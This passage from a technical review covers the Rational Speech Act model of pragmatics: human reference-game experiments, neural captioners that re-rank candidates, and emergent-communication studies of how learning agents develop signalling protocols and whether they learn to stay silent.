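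To test the model, Degen and colleagues had pairs of people play a reference game through a chat box and analysed 2,076 descriptions. Speakers added unnecessary colours much more often than unnecessary sizes, and did so more when more of the other objects differed in colour from the target. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the results for each condition, and at 0.85 when the researchers separated the results by kind of object. The best estimates of how well a word fits an object were 0.79 for size and 0.88 for colour, with costs close to zero. The near-zero costs probably depend on the exponential step. The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers estimated the degrees of fit from the same descriptions, and some predictions were easy, such as that people would seldom use a word that didn't identify the target.

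In a second experiment, the degrees of fit came from other participants, who rated how typical various foods were of their names. The average rating for "banana" was 0.98 for a yellow banana, 0.66 for a brown one and 0.42 for a blue one. Across 1,827 descriptions, speakers mentioned colour more often when the object was less typical. They sometimes said just "banana" for a yellow banana even when another banana was visible, presumably because they expected the listener to choose the more typical one. The best version of the model combined the ratings with estimated values for colour words and nouns, had no cost for words, and correlated with the data at 0.94. This is stronger support for graded meanings, though it doesn't rule out other influences on speakers, such as how noticeable a colour is.

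### When one state is much more likely

The basic model has a more serious problem when one state is much more likely than the others, as in the earlier example of "Mary came" when Peter usually comes too. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, derive a condition for the listener to treat the sentence as evidence that Peter came too:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{both came})}{P(\text{only Mary came})} > C(\text{"but not Peter"})-C(\text{"and Peter"})$$

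In the Rational Speech Act model, hearing "Mary came" can make a listener more confident that Peter came too. With utterance costs of 1 for "but not Peter" and 0.5 for "and Peter", this happens when the prior probability that both came is above 0.62. For example, with the rationality parameter α set to 3, the sentence raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.997. If the prior is 0.50, the sentence lowers it to 0.33, which is closer to how people understand such answers.

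Cremers and colleagues compared nine versions of RSA, including the "wonky world" model that Degen, Tessler and Goodman proposed in 2015. In this model, the listener suspects that the speaker may not share the usual expectations, and gives those expectations less weight if they would make "Mary came" an odd thing to say. If the listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to assume a prior of 0.90 or 0.50, then after hearing "Mary came" the listener assigns a probability of 0.71 to both having come, which seems much better than 0.997.

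But Cremers and colleagues object that this listener never had a prior of 0.90. Its prior was 0.70, the average of the two priors, so the sentence hardly changed its belief. When they let the listener keep its own prior of 0.90 and be unsure only about what the speaker assumes, the sentence raises its belief to 0.93 in this example, and the unwanted inference returns.

Another group of repairs treats "Mary came" as ambiguous between its plain meaning and "only Mary came". In one version, the speaker avoids any sentence that is false under either meaning. If the question is who came, she then can't use "Mary came" to convey that Mary and the other person both came, however likely that was.

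Cremers and colleagues tested the models on both which messages people chose and how they interpreted them. Prior beliefs affected people's choice of message, as RSA predicts, but people didn't interpret "Mary came" as evidence that Peter had come too. The models that fitted best allowed "Mary came" to mean "only Mary came", and they also had to relax either the assumption that speaker and listener share all their information or the assumption that both are rational. The results therefore support RSA's balance of informativity and cost, but that balance alone couldn't produce the human interpretation.

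### Applying the human evidence to machines

A program could interpret people's words more accurately than human listeners. In the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues, speakers said "blue" 32 per cent of the time when they meant the blue boot and 6 per cent when they meant the blue mitt. If the two objects are equally likely targets, Bayes' rule gives the blue boot a probability of 0.84 after "blue". Human listeners chose it only 49 per cent of the time. A machine may therefore benefit from a pragmatic listener model even though the evidence that human listeners reason pragmatically is weak.

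The same figures suggest that a program shouldn't rely on people to draw the inference. It should say "blue boot", even though a perfect RSA listener would often understand "blue". It should also be careful about stating the obvious, because people may look for a hidden point. In Rees and Rohde's *Availability and Timing of Informativity Inferences* (2023), people read a child's remark that some library walls were blue. They were more likely to infer that the colour had changed if the child knew the library well.

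The human data can't establish which settings will work when both sides are machines. Two programs with the same priors and costs could agree to use "Mary came" for "both came", even though that would sound odd in English. The degrees of fit that Degen and colleagues estimated also describe people looking at photographs. Two programs that read exact sizes from the same database gain nothing from adding "blue" to "small", but a robot whose camera confuses colours in poor light might need the size as well. A designer would have to measure how reliably each machine interprets each word before deciding which extra words are worth sending.

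## Adding the framework's reasoning to trained speakers and listeners

Because nobody can write down the literal meaning of every sentence that might describe a photograph, several research groups have used a trained neural network as RSA's literal listener. The network estimates which picture a sentence describes, and the rest of the reasoning stays much the same.

### Sampling captions and choosing the best

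Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a speaker that describes one of two clip-art scenes so that a person can pick it out. In one target scene, an owl wears a hat and sits in a tree. "The owl is wearing a hat" is accurate, but only "the owl is sitting in the tree" distinguishes the target from the other scene.

Their method has four steps:

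1. Train a base speaker to caption single scenes, and a base listener to match captions to scenes. Ordinary captions are enough for both, because the listener can practise on the correct scene and another one picked at random.
2. Draw a batch of captions for the target from the base speaker, which ignores the other scene.
3. Use the base listener to estimate how likely each caption is to lead somebody to the target.
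4. Re-rank the captions by this score and send the best one.

In RSA's terms, the base listener is L0 and the batch of captions is the set of alternatives. The speaker always sends the caption with the highest score, so α is infinite.

Scoring captions only by their effect on a network can reward strange wording that the network happens to respond to but nobody would write. Andreas and Klein therefore gave some weight, *w*, to the probability that the base speaker S0 would produce the caption:

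$$\text{score}(u)=S_0(u\mid s)^{w}\,L_0(s\mid u)^{1-w}$$

They set *w* to 0.02, which makes the second factor far more important. If the listener assigns the target a probability of 1 given one caption and 1/2 given another, the first caption wins unless the base speaker is 2<sup>49</sup> (about 560 trillion) times more likely to produce the second. Even this small weight kept the captions natural. People rated their fluency at 4.8 out of 5, the same as the base speaker's.

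People then tried to identify the target from each system's captions:

| Speaker | Correct, all pairs | Correct, scenes that differ by one object |
|---|---|---|
| Base speaker | 64% | 53% |
| Network trained to contrast scenes | 69% | 58% |
| Re-ranking 100 captions | 81% | 68% |

The re-ranking speaker combined two networks that had learned simpler tasks, which let it tell two scenes apart without ever learning from examples of people doing so.

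### Where the alternatives come from

RSA's speaker equation divides the weight of each utterance by the total weight of all the alternatives. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10<sup>30</sup> strings of ten words, so no computer can add up their weights one at a time. The total also can't be built up word by word, as it can in some language problems, because the listener network scores a whole sentence and that score doesn't break down into a contribution from each word.

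A speaker that only has to produce the best sentence must still find it, but can skip computing the total, which is the same for every sentence about a given target. A pragmatic listener needs the total because it compares how likely a speaker would be to say "blue" for different targets, and the total varies by target.

Sampling avoids the sum by considering only sentences that the base speaker is fairly likely to produce. In Andreas and Klein's development tests, accuracy was 66 per cent with one sample, 75 with ten, 83 with 100 and 85 with 1,000. Sampling can fail when the base speaker rarely mentions the detail that matters. If one caption in 100 mentions it, ten samples have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a caption, and 100 samples have about a 63 per cent chance.

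Another approach is to do the computationally demanding reasoning during training, so that the finished speaker can produce a good sentence straight away. Andreas and Klein tried this by training a network to imitate their re-ranking speaker. It reached only 69 per cent in development tests, compared with 83 for the re-ranking speaker and 66 for the base speaker. They suggested that the network might have been too shallow, or that its training examples, which used random pairs of scenes, were too easy to teach it much about difficult pairs.

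White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a speaker to communicate successfully with an internal model of the listener, instead of having it imitate finished captions. They call this amortizing the reasoning because the speaker reasons about the listener during training and doesn't have to repeat the work in each conversation. In their simulations, the trained speaker quickly produced effective and concise descriptions. Its success depends on the quality of the internal listener, and a new kind of listener may require more training. *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2022) adapts the same components to compare an RSA speaker with a network that learns from descriptions of objects in context. The network needs no listener model when it speaks, but its training examples must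 show which other objects were present.

Large language models offer a more flexible source of alternatives. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had a language model propose descriptions of a target and judge whether each was true of each object. Program code then calculated what share of the other objects each description ruled out. If no description ruled out all the others, the program kept the best descriptions and prompted the language model to add a detail, for up to five rounds. This could find a long but necessary description that a single batch of samples might miss.

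That program uses an older procedure for generating descriptions instead of the RSA equations, but an RSA speaker could get its alternatives from the same source. Across three case studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives. When used to make judgments, the models did better on intuitive questions than on formal or theoretical measures. A designer might therefore use a language model to write the candidate messages but calculate quantities such as informativity separately.

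### A listener for colour descriptions

*Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) applied similar methods to understanding what people say. The researchers paired players online for a game in which one player described a patch of colour and the other picked it out of three. They collected 53,365 messages from 948 games. Human listeners picked the right patch 97 per cent of the time when all the colours were clearly different, and 83 per cent when they were all similar.

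The base listener network turned a description into a region of colour space without using the three patches, then compared each patch with that region. The base speaker network used all three patches. To interpret a message, the program drew eight descriptions of each colour from the base speaker and added the message itself. It then estimated how likely a pragmatic speaker would be to choose the actual message for each colour. It repeated this eight times with new samples and averaged the results.

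In one round, a person described an ordinary blue patch as "blue" when the other patches were bright cyan and purplish brown. The base listener gave the cyan a 91 per cent probability, but it also chose the cyan after "true blue" and "light blue", which the base speaker had generated for the ordinary blue. Far fewer of the available descriptions would have identified the ordinary blue than the cyan. "Blue" was therefore stronger evidence for the ordinary blue than the base listener's probabilities implied, and the pragmatic listener raised its probability from 9 to 68 per cent.

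The same reasoning can also cause mistakes. If the colour that is hard to describe isn't the target, the pragmatic listener may give it too much weight. Across the development data, the gain from RSA was small:

| Listener | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base listener | 83.30% |
| Base listener with RSA reasoning | 83.95% |
| Base speaker, turned into a listener by Bayes' rule | 80.51% |
| Blend of the base listener and the converted speaker | 84.72% |
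| Blend of all three | 84.84% |
| People | 90.40% |

RSA reasoning raised the base listener's accuracy by 0.65 percentage points, while blending in the converted speaker raised it by 1.42. Adding RSA reasoning to that blend gained only another 0.12 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from a second network that took all three colours into account. On the final test data, the full system raised accuracy from 85.08 to 86.98 per cent, closing about a third of the gap to human listeners, who scored 91.08. It helped mainly when some of the colours were similar.

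### When both sides know part of the answer

In these games, only the speaker has information that the listener needs. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extended RSA to conversations in which each side has part of the answer. In the paper's card game, each card in a row has a letter, A or B, and a number, 1 or 2. One player sees only the letters and the other only the numbers. They take turns naming a position and try to find the card marked A1.

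Suppose the letters are A, A, B and the numbers are 2, 1, 1. The first player names position 1, where it sees an A. The second player sees a 2 there, so it names position 2. The first player sees an A at position 2 and now knows the answer.

The speaker in this model has to allow for everything the listener might privately know:

$$S_t(u\mid m_S,h)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{m_L,\,y}B_t(m_L,y\mid m_S)\,\big[\log L_t(y\mid u,m_L,h)-C(u)\big]\Big)$$

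Here *m*<sub>S</sub> and *m*<sub>L</sub> are the private information of the speaker and the listener, *y* is the answer they are looking for, and *h* is the conversation so far. *B*<sub>t</sub> is the speaker's belief about the listener's information and the answer. After each message from its partner, the speaker revises this belief by estimating how likely the partner would have been to send that message with each possible hand of cards.

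Estienne and colleagues simulated 500 rounds with α at 2.5. The full model found the right answer more often than versions that took messages literally or didn't track what the partner's earlier messages had revealed. Adding a rule against returning to positions the players had already abandoned made no difference to the full model, presumably because its beliefs already covered this.

The results depended heavily on α. The full model also performed better at other values above 1, but at 1 or below, all the versions with repeated reasoning eventually gave every option the same probability. Zaslavsky and colleagues had found a similar loss of information in ordinary RSA at low values of α, as described earlier.

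Keeping track of two sets of private information takes a lot of computation. The number of steps in each round of reasoning is proportional to the product of the number of possible hands for each player, the number of possible answers and the number of available messages. That product is 768 for three cards and about 115 million for ten. Estienne and colleagues also applied the model to conversations between a doctor and a patient, using a small language model to estimate how likely each sentence was. The conversations came from templates, which kept the list of possible sentences manageable. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

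### Reasoning on top of an invented protocol

*Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language* (Kang, Wang and de Melo, 2020) applied RSA to agents that invent their own signals, using the agents' learned behavior as the signals' literal meanings. The trained receiver network served as L0 and the trained sender network as S0.

The two networks first trained on a million rounds of a game much like the photograph game described earlier. In each round the sender had to identify one of two computer-generated objects, which came in eight colours and five shapes. It could send up to five symbols from an alphabet of 17. The agents had different views of the target, so they couldn't succeed just by comparing pixels.

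After training, Kang and colleagues kept the networks fixed and tested them on 1,000 new objects. The agents succeeded 90.1 per cent of the time when each made its most probable choice. But their messages mostly described colour, so they did little better than chance in the about 200 test cases where the two objects had the same or similar colours.

For those cases, the agents needed to use their existing signals differently. Each began with the sender's most probable messages for the two objects, up to a combined probability of 75 per cent, and then reasoned about its partner:

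$$S_{k+1}(u\mid s)\propto\big[L_k(s\mid u)\,S_0(u\mid s)\big]^{\alpha},\qquad L_{k+1}(s\mid u)\propto S_{k+1}(u\mid s)$$

This is the usual RSA recursion with a cost of −log S0(*u*|*s*), so a message has a higher cost the less often the sender would normally use it for that object. Kang and colleagues set α to 1 for RSA. They compared RSA with IBR, in which each side always makes its single best choice, and with a method based on finding equilibria.

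| Method | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.1% | 53.0% |
| Only the sender reasons | 90.6% | 56.6% |
| RSA, two rounds | 91.9% | 55.9% |
| RSA, until nothing changes | 93.1% | 62.0% |
| IBR, until nothing changes | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| Equilibrium selection | 98.8% | 94.0% |

These figures come from the revised version of December 2020. The June preprint by Kang and colleagues reported lower accuracy for RSA in the hard cases, at 54.0 per cent after two rounds and 55.1 per cent at the end. Its equation also multiplied by the sender's probabilities from the previous round, whereas the revised equation uses the sender's original probabilities in every round. The results for IBR and equilibrium selection are the same in both versions, and so is the ranking of the three methods.

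### Why RSA did so much worse than IBR

IBR also involves reasoning about a partner, so the poor result for RSA is evidence against choosing messages too randomly rather than against such reasoning. Kang and colleagues explain the gap using a quantity that combines unpredictability with successful communication, which Zaslavsky and colleagues showed the recursion increases. At α = 1, the two count equally, so the agents' choices stay vague.

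For example, suppose two objects, X and Y, look alike. The sender gives message A a probability of 0.80 for X and 0.60 for Y, and message B the remaining probability. The receiver gives X a probability of 0.60 after A and 0.35 after B. Without reasoning, each agent chooses its most probable option, so the sender uses A for both objects, the receiver always picks X, and they succeed half the time.

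Now let both agents reason with the equations above, then draw the message and the answer at random from the resulting probabilities:

| α | Success after one round | Two rounds | Three rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 66% | 72% | 83% |
| 4 | 70% | 96% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Infinite, as in IBR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At α = 1, the sender still uses A for Y a fifth of the time no matter how many rounds the agents complete, whereas the same recursion at α = 4 soon gives each object its own message. Kang and colleagues didn't include RSA with an intermediate α in their experiment, so we can't tell how much a higher α would have reduced IBR's advantage.

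Choosing randomly at the last step also affects success. In the example, agents that reason at α = 1 but then act on their most probable option succeed every time after a single round. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published, a reviewer similarly suggested that RSA would probably improve in the experiment if the receiver picked its most probable answer instead of sampling one. A designer can therefore use probabilities to reason about a partner without making the agent's final decision random.

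### Agreeing on a code without discussing it

In equilibrium selection, each agent lists the possible sender codes, which assign a message to each object, and receiver codes, which assign an object to each message. It keeps the pairs that would let the receiver identify both objects correctly, and rates them by how closely they match each agent's habits. A pair is an equilibrium if neither agent could do better by changing only its own code.

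If one equilibrium is best for both agents, they use it. Otherwise they look for a message that stands for the same object in every equilibrium where the sender uses it, and if they find none, they choose at random. Searching for an unambiguous message made a large difference, since accuracy in the hard cases was only 74.6 per cent without it. The agents don't have to discuss their choice, because both make the same calculation from the same numbers.

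With this method, the agents found uses for messages they had rarely sent before. After training alone, the sender used "okccc" for almost all yellow and white objects. With equilibrium selection, it used "okdcc" for some white objects and "okncc" for some yellow ones on the right. The trained networks already treated these messages slightly differently, but the difference was useful only when both agents reasoned about it. When only the sender reasoned, it sometimes sent a helpful new message that the receiver did not recognize.

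Reasoning improved success, but it also moved senders away from their original habits. In the hard cases that succeeded, those habits gave the chosen message an average probability of 0.56 without reasoning, 0.43 with IBR and 0.36 with equilibrium selection. This may not matter when both programs use the same method, but the less habitual messages could confuse a partner that knows only the usual code.

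Equilibrium selection also quickly becomes impractical as the number of candidate messages grows. With two objects, there are about 800 combinations for five messages and about 400 million for 20. RSA and IBR need only about 40 calculations per round in the 20-message case. Kang and colleagues could use equilibrium selection because their agents had very few plausible messages for each object. A second reviewer at NeurIPS questioned whether it would be workable with natural language.

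### When the copy of the partner is slightly wrong

In the results so far, each agent had an exact copy of its partner's network. Kang and colleagues then had each agent learn a copy by interacting with its partner for 100,000 rounds. The copies were close to the originals, with average similarity scores of 96.6 per cent for the sender and 97.0 per cent for the receiver. Accuracy in the hard cases still fell sharply:

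| Method | Exact copy | Learned copy | Share of the gain over no reasoning that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sender reasons | 56.6% | 53.0% | None |
| RSA | 62.0% | 54.3% | 14% |
| IBR | 80.6% | 68.6% | 57% |
| Equilibrium selection | 94.0% | 69.9% | 41% |

Equilibrium selection had been 13.4 points ahead of IBR, but with learned copies its lead was only 1.3 points, less than the variation between test runs. Most of its advantage had come from both agents making exactly the same calculation, because a small difference between their numbers can lead them to choose different codes.

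A similarity of 97 per cent also doesn't show how often a copy makes the same choice as the real agent. The score is the cosine similarity of two sets of probabilities, which measures how closely their proportions match. Suppose the real receiver gives two objects probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while the copy gives them 0.45 and 0.55. Their similarity is 98 per cent, yet they favour different objects. Such errors matter most when two objects are hard to tell apart, which is also when the agents most need to reason about each other. A designer should therefore test a partner model on difficult cases, because a high average score can hide these errors.

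Using the learned copies is still an easy test, because each agent trained with the partner it would later meet. A NeurIPS reviewer called perfect partner models a very strong assumption and learned copies a fairly weak relaxation of it. A new partner might use an unrelated code. It might also reason to a different depth, a problem that *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) studies.

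Kang and colleagues also tried a simpler form of shared expectation in the video game StarCraft II, where three allied units fought four computer-controlled enemies. The units' messages were lists of numbers. Each sender subtracted the values its partner would expect, and the receiver added them back, so a message of all zeros meant "as expected". This method's advantage over the original system grew as the researchers randomly deleted more messages. Because the method works quite differently from those in the reference game, the result is better evidence for sending only what differs from expectation than for RSA or equilibrium selection.

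### Training agents that already reason

Kang and colleagues added reasoning only after the agents had finished learning, so it couldn't affect which signals they invented. Other researchers have included it in training. One of the NeurIPS reviewers cites Tomlin and Pavlick (2019) as an earlier example in which agents invented their signals.

Ohmer, Franke and König (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity in Pragmatic Agents*, combined RSA with gradual learning of word meanings. They were interested in young children's mutual exclusivity bias. A child who sees a cup and an unfamiliar object and hears the new word "dax" usually assumes that the word refers to the unfamiliar object. Ordinary neural networks tend not to show this bias.

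RSA can produce this bias even when the new word has no meaning yet. Suppose a literal listener sees a cup and an unfamiliar object. On hearing "cup", it is 90 per cent sure the speaker means the cup, but on hearing "dax", it considers the two objects equally likely. At α = 1, a speaker would say "dax" for the cup 36 per cent of the time and for the unfamiliar object 83 per cent of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "dax" therefore gives the unfamiliar object a probability of 70 per cent. If the agent then learns from that interpretation, the temporary inference can become part of the word's lasting meaning.

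Ohmer and colleagues found that both parts of this process helped reproduce how the bias develops in children. The agents needed to reason about the speaker when they heard a word, and to collect evidence over time that each word goes with one object. Their agents learned words that already had a correct meaning, so the work shows how reasoning can shape learning but doesn't test whether two agents would invent a better protocol.

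Bhatt and Buro (2021) addressed that question in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging for Multi-Agent Communication*. They first showed that agents learning separately in simple signalling games can settle on a poor protocol. In the three-state game described earlier, with rewards of 5, 5 and 2 points, the sender may use one signal for both the second and third states. The receiver then does best to choose the act that earns 5 points in the second state, and the average reward is 3.33 points instead of 4. The sender gains nothing by using a spare signal for the third state unless the receiver responds to it correctly, and the receiver has no reason to learn that response while the sender never uses the signal.

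Bhatt and Buro changed only how the sender chooses its messages. The sender simulates what the receiver would infer from each possible message and always sends the one that best helps the receiver work out what the sender has observed. With this change, the agents reached the best protocol in nearly all runs. The change also improved existing training methods in a grid world where two agents with partial information had to cooperate, although the sender there had to approximate the receiver's inference.

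## Whether agents that invent their own signals learn to stay silent

According to the silence rule, a speaker should send a message only if it gives the listener enough information to outweigh the penalty for sending it. Agents that learn from reward don't start with this rule, and in most experiments they don't learn to follow it unless messages are penalized. Introducing the penalty too early in training can stop the agents from communicating at all.

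### Long messages for common inputs

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker network to tell a listener network which of 1,000 inputs it had received. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time, 1,000 times as often as the rarest. In the setting closest to human language, a message could have up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, counting a marker that ends the message.

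The shortest possible code would send only the end marker, the nearest thing to silence in this game, for the most common input. It would add one symbol before the marker for the next 39 inputs and two for the rest. Its average message length, weighted by how often each input occurs, would be 2.29. The trained agents averaged 29.40 and used their longest messages for the most common inputs. Human languages do the opposite, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation.

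RSA explains part of this result. The speaker was not penalized for long messages, so it had no reason to be brief. But that doesn't explain why common inputs got the longest messages. Chaabouni and colleagues traced the preference for length to the listener. Untrained speakers showed no such preference, but untrained listeners responded more distinctly to trained speakers' long messages than to shorter codes, which made the long messages easier to tell apart. In an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues that the paper cites, people playing a laboratory game also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort.

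Agents can be economical in other ways without a penalty. Carlsson (2022), in *Efficient Communication via Reinforcement Learning*, reports that reward-trained agents divided up colours and numbers about as efficiently as human languages do. They used few words for many meanings but sent a signal in every round.

When Chaabouni and colleagues penalized each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.22 symbols, and common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones. Training also became slower and fewer runs succeeded. With the largest penalties, the researchers couldn't train the agents to communicate at all.

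### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, made two changes to the same game. Their "lazy" speaker pays a penalty for length, but only once communication works. If *a* is the share of inputs the listener identifies correctly, weighted by frequency, the penalty per symbol is

$$\frac{a^{45}}{10}$$

In "LazImpa: Lazy and Impatient neural agents learn to communicate efficiently", the weight of the penalty on message length is less than 0.001 at 90 per cent accuracy, 0.064 at 99 per cent and 0.1 at 100 per cent. The "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol instead of waiting for the end of the message. Its training score averages all the guesses, so it does better when the useful symbols come first.

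| Code | Average length, all inputs equal | Average length, weighted by frequency | Informative symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 29.6 | 29.9 | 11% |
| Lazy speaker, impatient listener | 5.5 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Words in four human languages | 5.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Most economical code | 3.0 | 2.3 | 100% |

Rita and colleagues counted a symbol as informative if replacing it at random changed the listener's guess. Standard messages had only about three such symbols, all near the end, after many uninformative ones.

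The length penalty didn't work alone because the useful symbols came at the end of each message. With a lazy speaker and an ordinary listener, shortening a message removed those symbols. Accuracy dropped, which turned the penalty off, and the messages stayed long. An impatient listener without a lazy speaker gave common inputs shorter messages than rare ones, but the average length stayed at about 20. The agents needed both changes, so a designer who wants brief messages may have to change how the listener learns as well as penalize the speaker for length.

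### A maze where one of the symbols means nothing was sent

In these games nearly every input needs its own message, so the speaker has few chances to stay silent. Other experiments rule out silence. In Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues' *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), for example, agents in a population take turns speaking and listening, and each speaker must utter exactly one symbol.

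Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, gave the speaker a choice. The speaker could see a whole maze but couldn't move, and it helped a listener find a target there. In the main version, the listener started at the bottom centre and the target was in one of the four corners. The shortest route took nine steps and included two junctions. Both agents earned 1 point if the listener arrived within 100 steps, and each step of delay reduced that reward by 1 per cent.

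The speaker had five symbols, one of which was a null message that was always free. The listener saw either nothing or the three squares directly ahead, and some listeners also had a memory of earlier steps. Kalinowska and colleagues compared three regimes:

1. Free messages, where the listener received one of the five symbols at every step.
2. A penalty on the speaker for each message other than the null one. The penalty was either fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 points, or started at zero and rose during training.
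3. An opportunity cost, where the listener received a message only if it had stayed in place on the previous step to ask for one.

| Regime | Did the agents learn the task? | How much did they communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | Yes | A message at every step |
| Fixed penalty | Few pairs did so reliably | Less, when they succeeded |
| Rising penalty | Yes | Only slightly less than with free messages |
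| Asking costs a move | Yes | Least of all |

The agents in the third regime came close to the ideal number of messages. For a listener without memory, that number is two if it can see the squares ahead (one for each junction) and nine if it can see nothing. The trained listeners asked for a message about 2.06 and 9.76 times, respectively. The third regime also led to the fewest messages in two other mazes, one with dead ends and one with four rooms and 32 possible targets, though the listener sometimes took a slightly longer route.

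Memory didn't reduce the number of requests as much as it could have. A listener with memory could have learned everything it needed from one early message, but listeners still tended to ask at the junctions, where they could act on the answer immediately. When Kalinowska and colleagues instead made the speaker send all its information at the start, the agents learned more slowly and seldom found the shortest route.

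The third regime shows that agents can learn not to communicate needlessly, but it doesn't test the silence rule for speakers, because the listener decides whether to communicate. A speaker can compare the surprisal of the state with the cost of a message, but a listener doesn't know the state and can only use the average surprisal of the possible answers. This average is 0.69 nats at a junction where left and right are equally likely and zero in a corridor with only one way forward, so asking twice is sensible.

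This difference matters when bad news is rare. The earlier backup monitor should report a failure when the penalty for sending a message is 0.5 nats. But an operator who faced the same penalty for asking each morning would learn only 0.20 nats on average, and so would never ask. Agents that speak only when asked could therefore avoid many messages but leave a failure unreported.

### Why an early penalty prevents communication

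A working protocol would have been worthwhile even with a fixed penalty of 0.05 per message, because two messages at the junctions would have lost the agents 0.10 points and helped them earn a full point. The agents failed because they never developed such a protocol. Kalinowska and colleagues found that penalized speakers sent few messages at the start of training, and suggest that this left the agents too little chance to explore a common language.

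The silence rule offers an explanation for why those speakers went quiet, though this is an inference from the theory and the experiment didn't test it. At first, the speaker's choice of symbol has nothing to do with the state. A listener who applies Bayes' rule to such a symbol keeps its prior beliefs, so the gain from the message is

$$\log L(s\mid u)-\log P(s)=\log P(s)-\log P(s)=0$$

Sending a symbol initially gains the speaker nothing, so if it has any positive cost, the speaker does best to stay silent. The listener then has no symbols to learn from, the symbols never acquire meanings, and the gain remains zero.

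A protocol that is only slightly informative doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the listener chooses between two equally likely options and earns 1 point for the right one. With a penalty of 0.05 per message, a message is worth sending only if it raises the listener's success rate from 50 per cent to above 55 per cent. Until messages are that informative, training pushes the speaker back towards silence.

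The same reasoning helps explain why an opportunity cost caused less trouble. Waiting one step reduces the listener's expected reward by 1 per cent. That is nearly 0.01 points if the pair usually reaches the target, about the same as the smallest fixed penalty, but only about 0.001 points if the pair succeeds one time in ten. The opportunity cost is therefore small at first and grows as the agents improve, much like the penalty that Rita and colleagues tied to accuracy.

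The rising penalty in the maze also started at zero, but it hardly reduced the number of messages. Kalinowska and colleagues observed that agents seemed unlikely to change a protocol once it worked. Silence would have been useful only if both agents had changed together. For instance, the null message could have meant "keep going", but a speaker that started using it would have confused a listener that had learned to expect a different symbol. As in Lewis's account of convention, neither agent gains by changing its part of the code alone.

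*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the difficulty lies in getting started. In one of its tasks, agents that had to learn a protocol from scratch often performed about as poorly as agents with no channel. They matched a hand-designed protocol when they had the same random starting conditions but a receiver that was already competent. This suggests that the channel could carry the necessary information, but at first no receiver could use it.

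*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives its agents a symbol for silence and a small penalty for sending anything else. This penalty increases gradually during training, and a second penalty discourages agents from never speaking. An RSA speaker wouldn't need the second penalty, because its messages have literal meanings from the start.

### Rewarding agents for using the channel

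Communication can also fail when sending a message carries no penalty. If a speaker sends random symbols and a listener ignores them, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches it to a channel that learning agents ignore.

To get agents out of this situation, Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues added two training incentives in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One rewards the speaker for sending different messages in different situations. The other rewards the listener for acting differently when it receives messages than it would without them. Neither requires the messages to be useful, but each gets one agent to use the channel, which gives the other something to gain from using it too.

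The researchers tested the incentives on two tasks. In the first, each agent saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum after receiving one of 20 possible messages. In the second, one agent could find treasure in a set of tunnels but couldn't reach it, while the other could reach it but had difficulty finding it. The table shows how many of 50 runs earned more than agents could without communicating:

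| Added incentive | Sum of two digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The order in which the agents improved supports the explanation. With the listening incentive, the speaker stood to gain from better communication before the listener did. With the signalling incentive, the order was reversed.

The resulting protocols were often poor. In a typical run of the treasure hunt, the first agent reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. The signalling incentive could also discourage silence if it stayed in place after the agents had learned to communicate, because it favours using all the symbols about equally often, whereas a backup monitor that follows the silence rule says nothing on 19 nights out of 20.

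### Learning when to send

Another approach is to give each agent a gate, with which it makes a separate decision at every step about whether to send anything. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) describes a system called IC3Net, in which such a gate was trained by reward. Several predators searched a grid for stationary prey, and any agent could share its internal state with the others.

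When the predators earned more as others reached the prey, they kept their gates open almost all the time. When they earned less as others reached it, they communicated rarely, and stopped once they had reached the prey themselves. The prey, which earned points for every step until a predator caught it, learned to send nothing. These agents became silent when talking would hurt them. Talking didn't hurt the cooperating predators, and sending messages carried no penalty, so the silence rule wouldn't predict that they would close their gates either. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, because this speeds up training.

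More recent results also suggest that giving agents the option of silence isn't enough to make them learn to use it. *MUTE* (2026) reports that cooperating agents sent messages nearly 100 per cent of the time, with or without a gate that let them stay silent. When agents share a reward that arrives much later, the benefit of leaving out one message is hard to detect during training. A direct penalty on messages reduced their number, but the agents were less selective about which ones they dropped. *MUTE* proposes training agents to communicate and then to unlearn messages that make little difference to the outcome. Agents trained this way sent the fewest messages of all the methods compared and won about as often as agents trained with the best of them.

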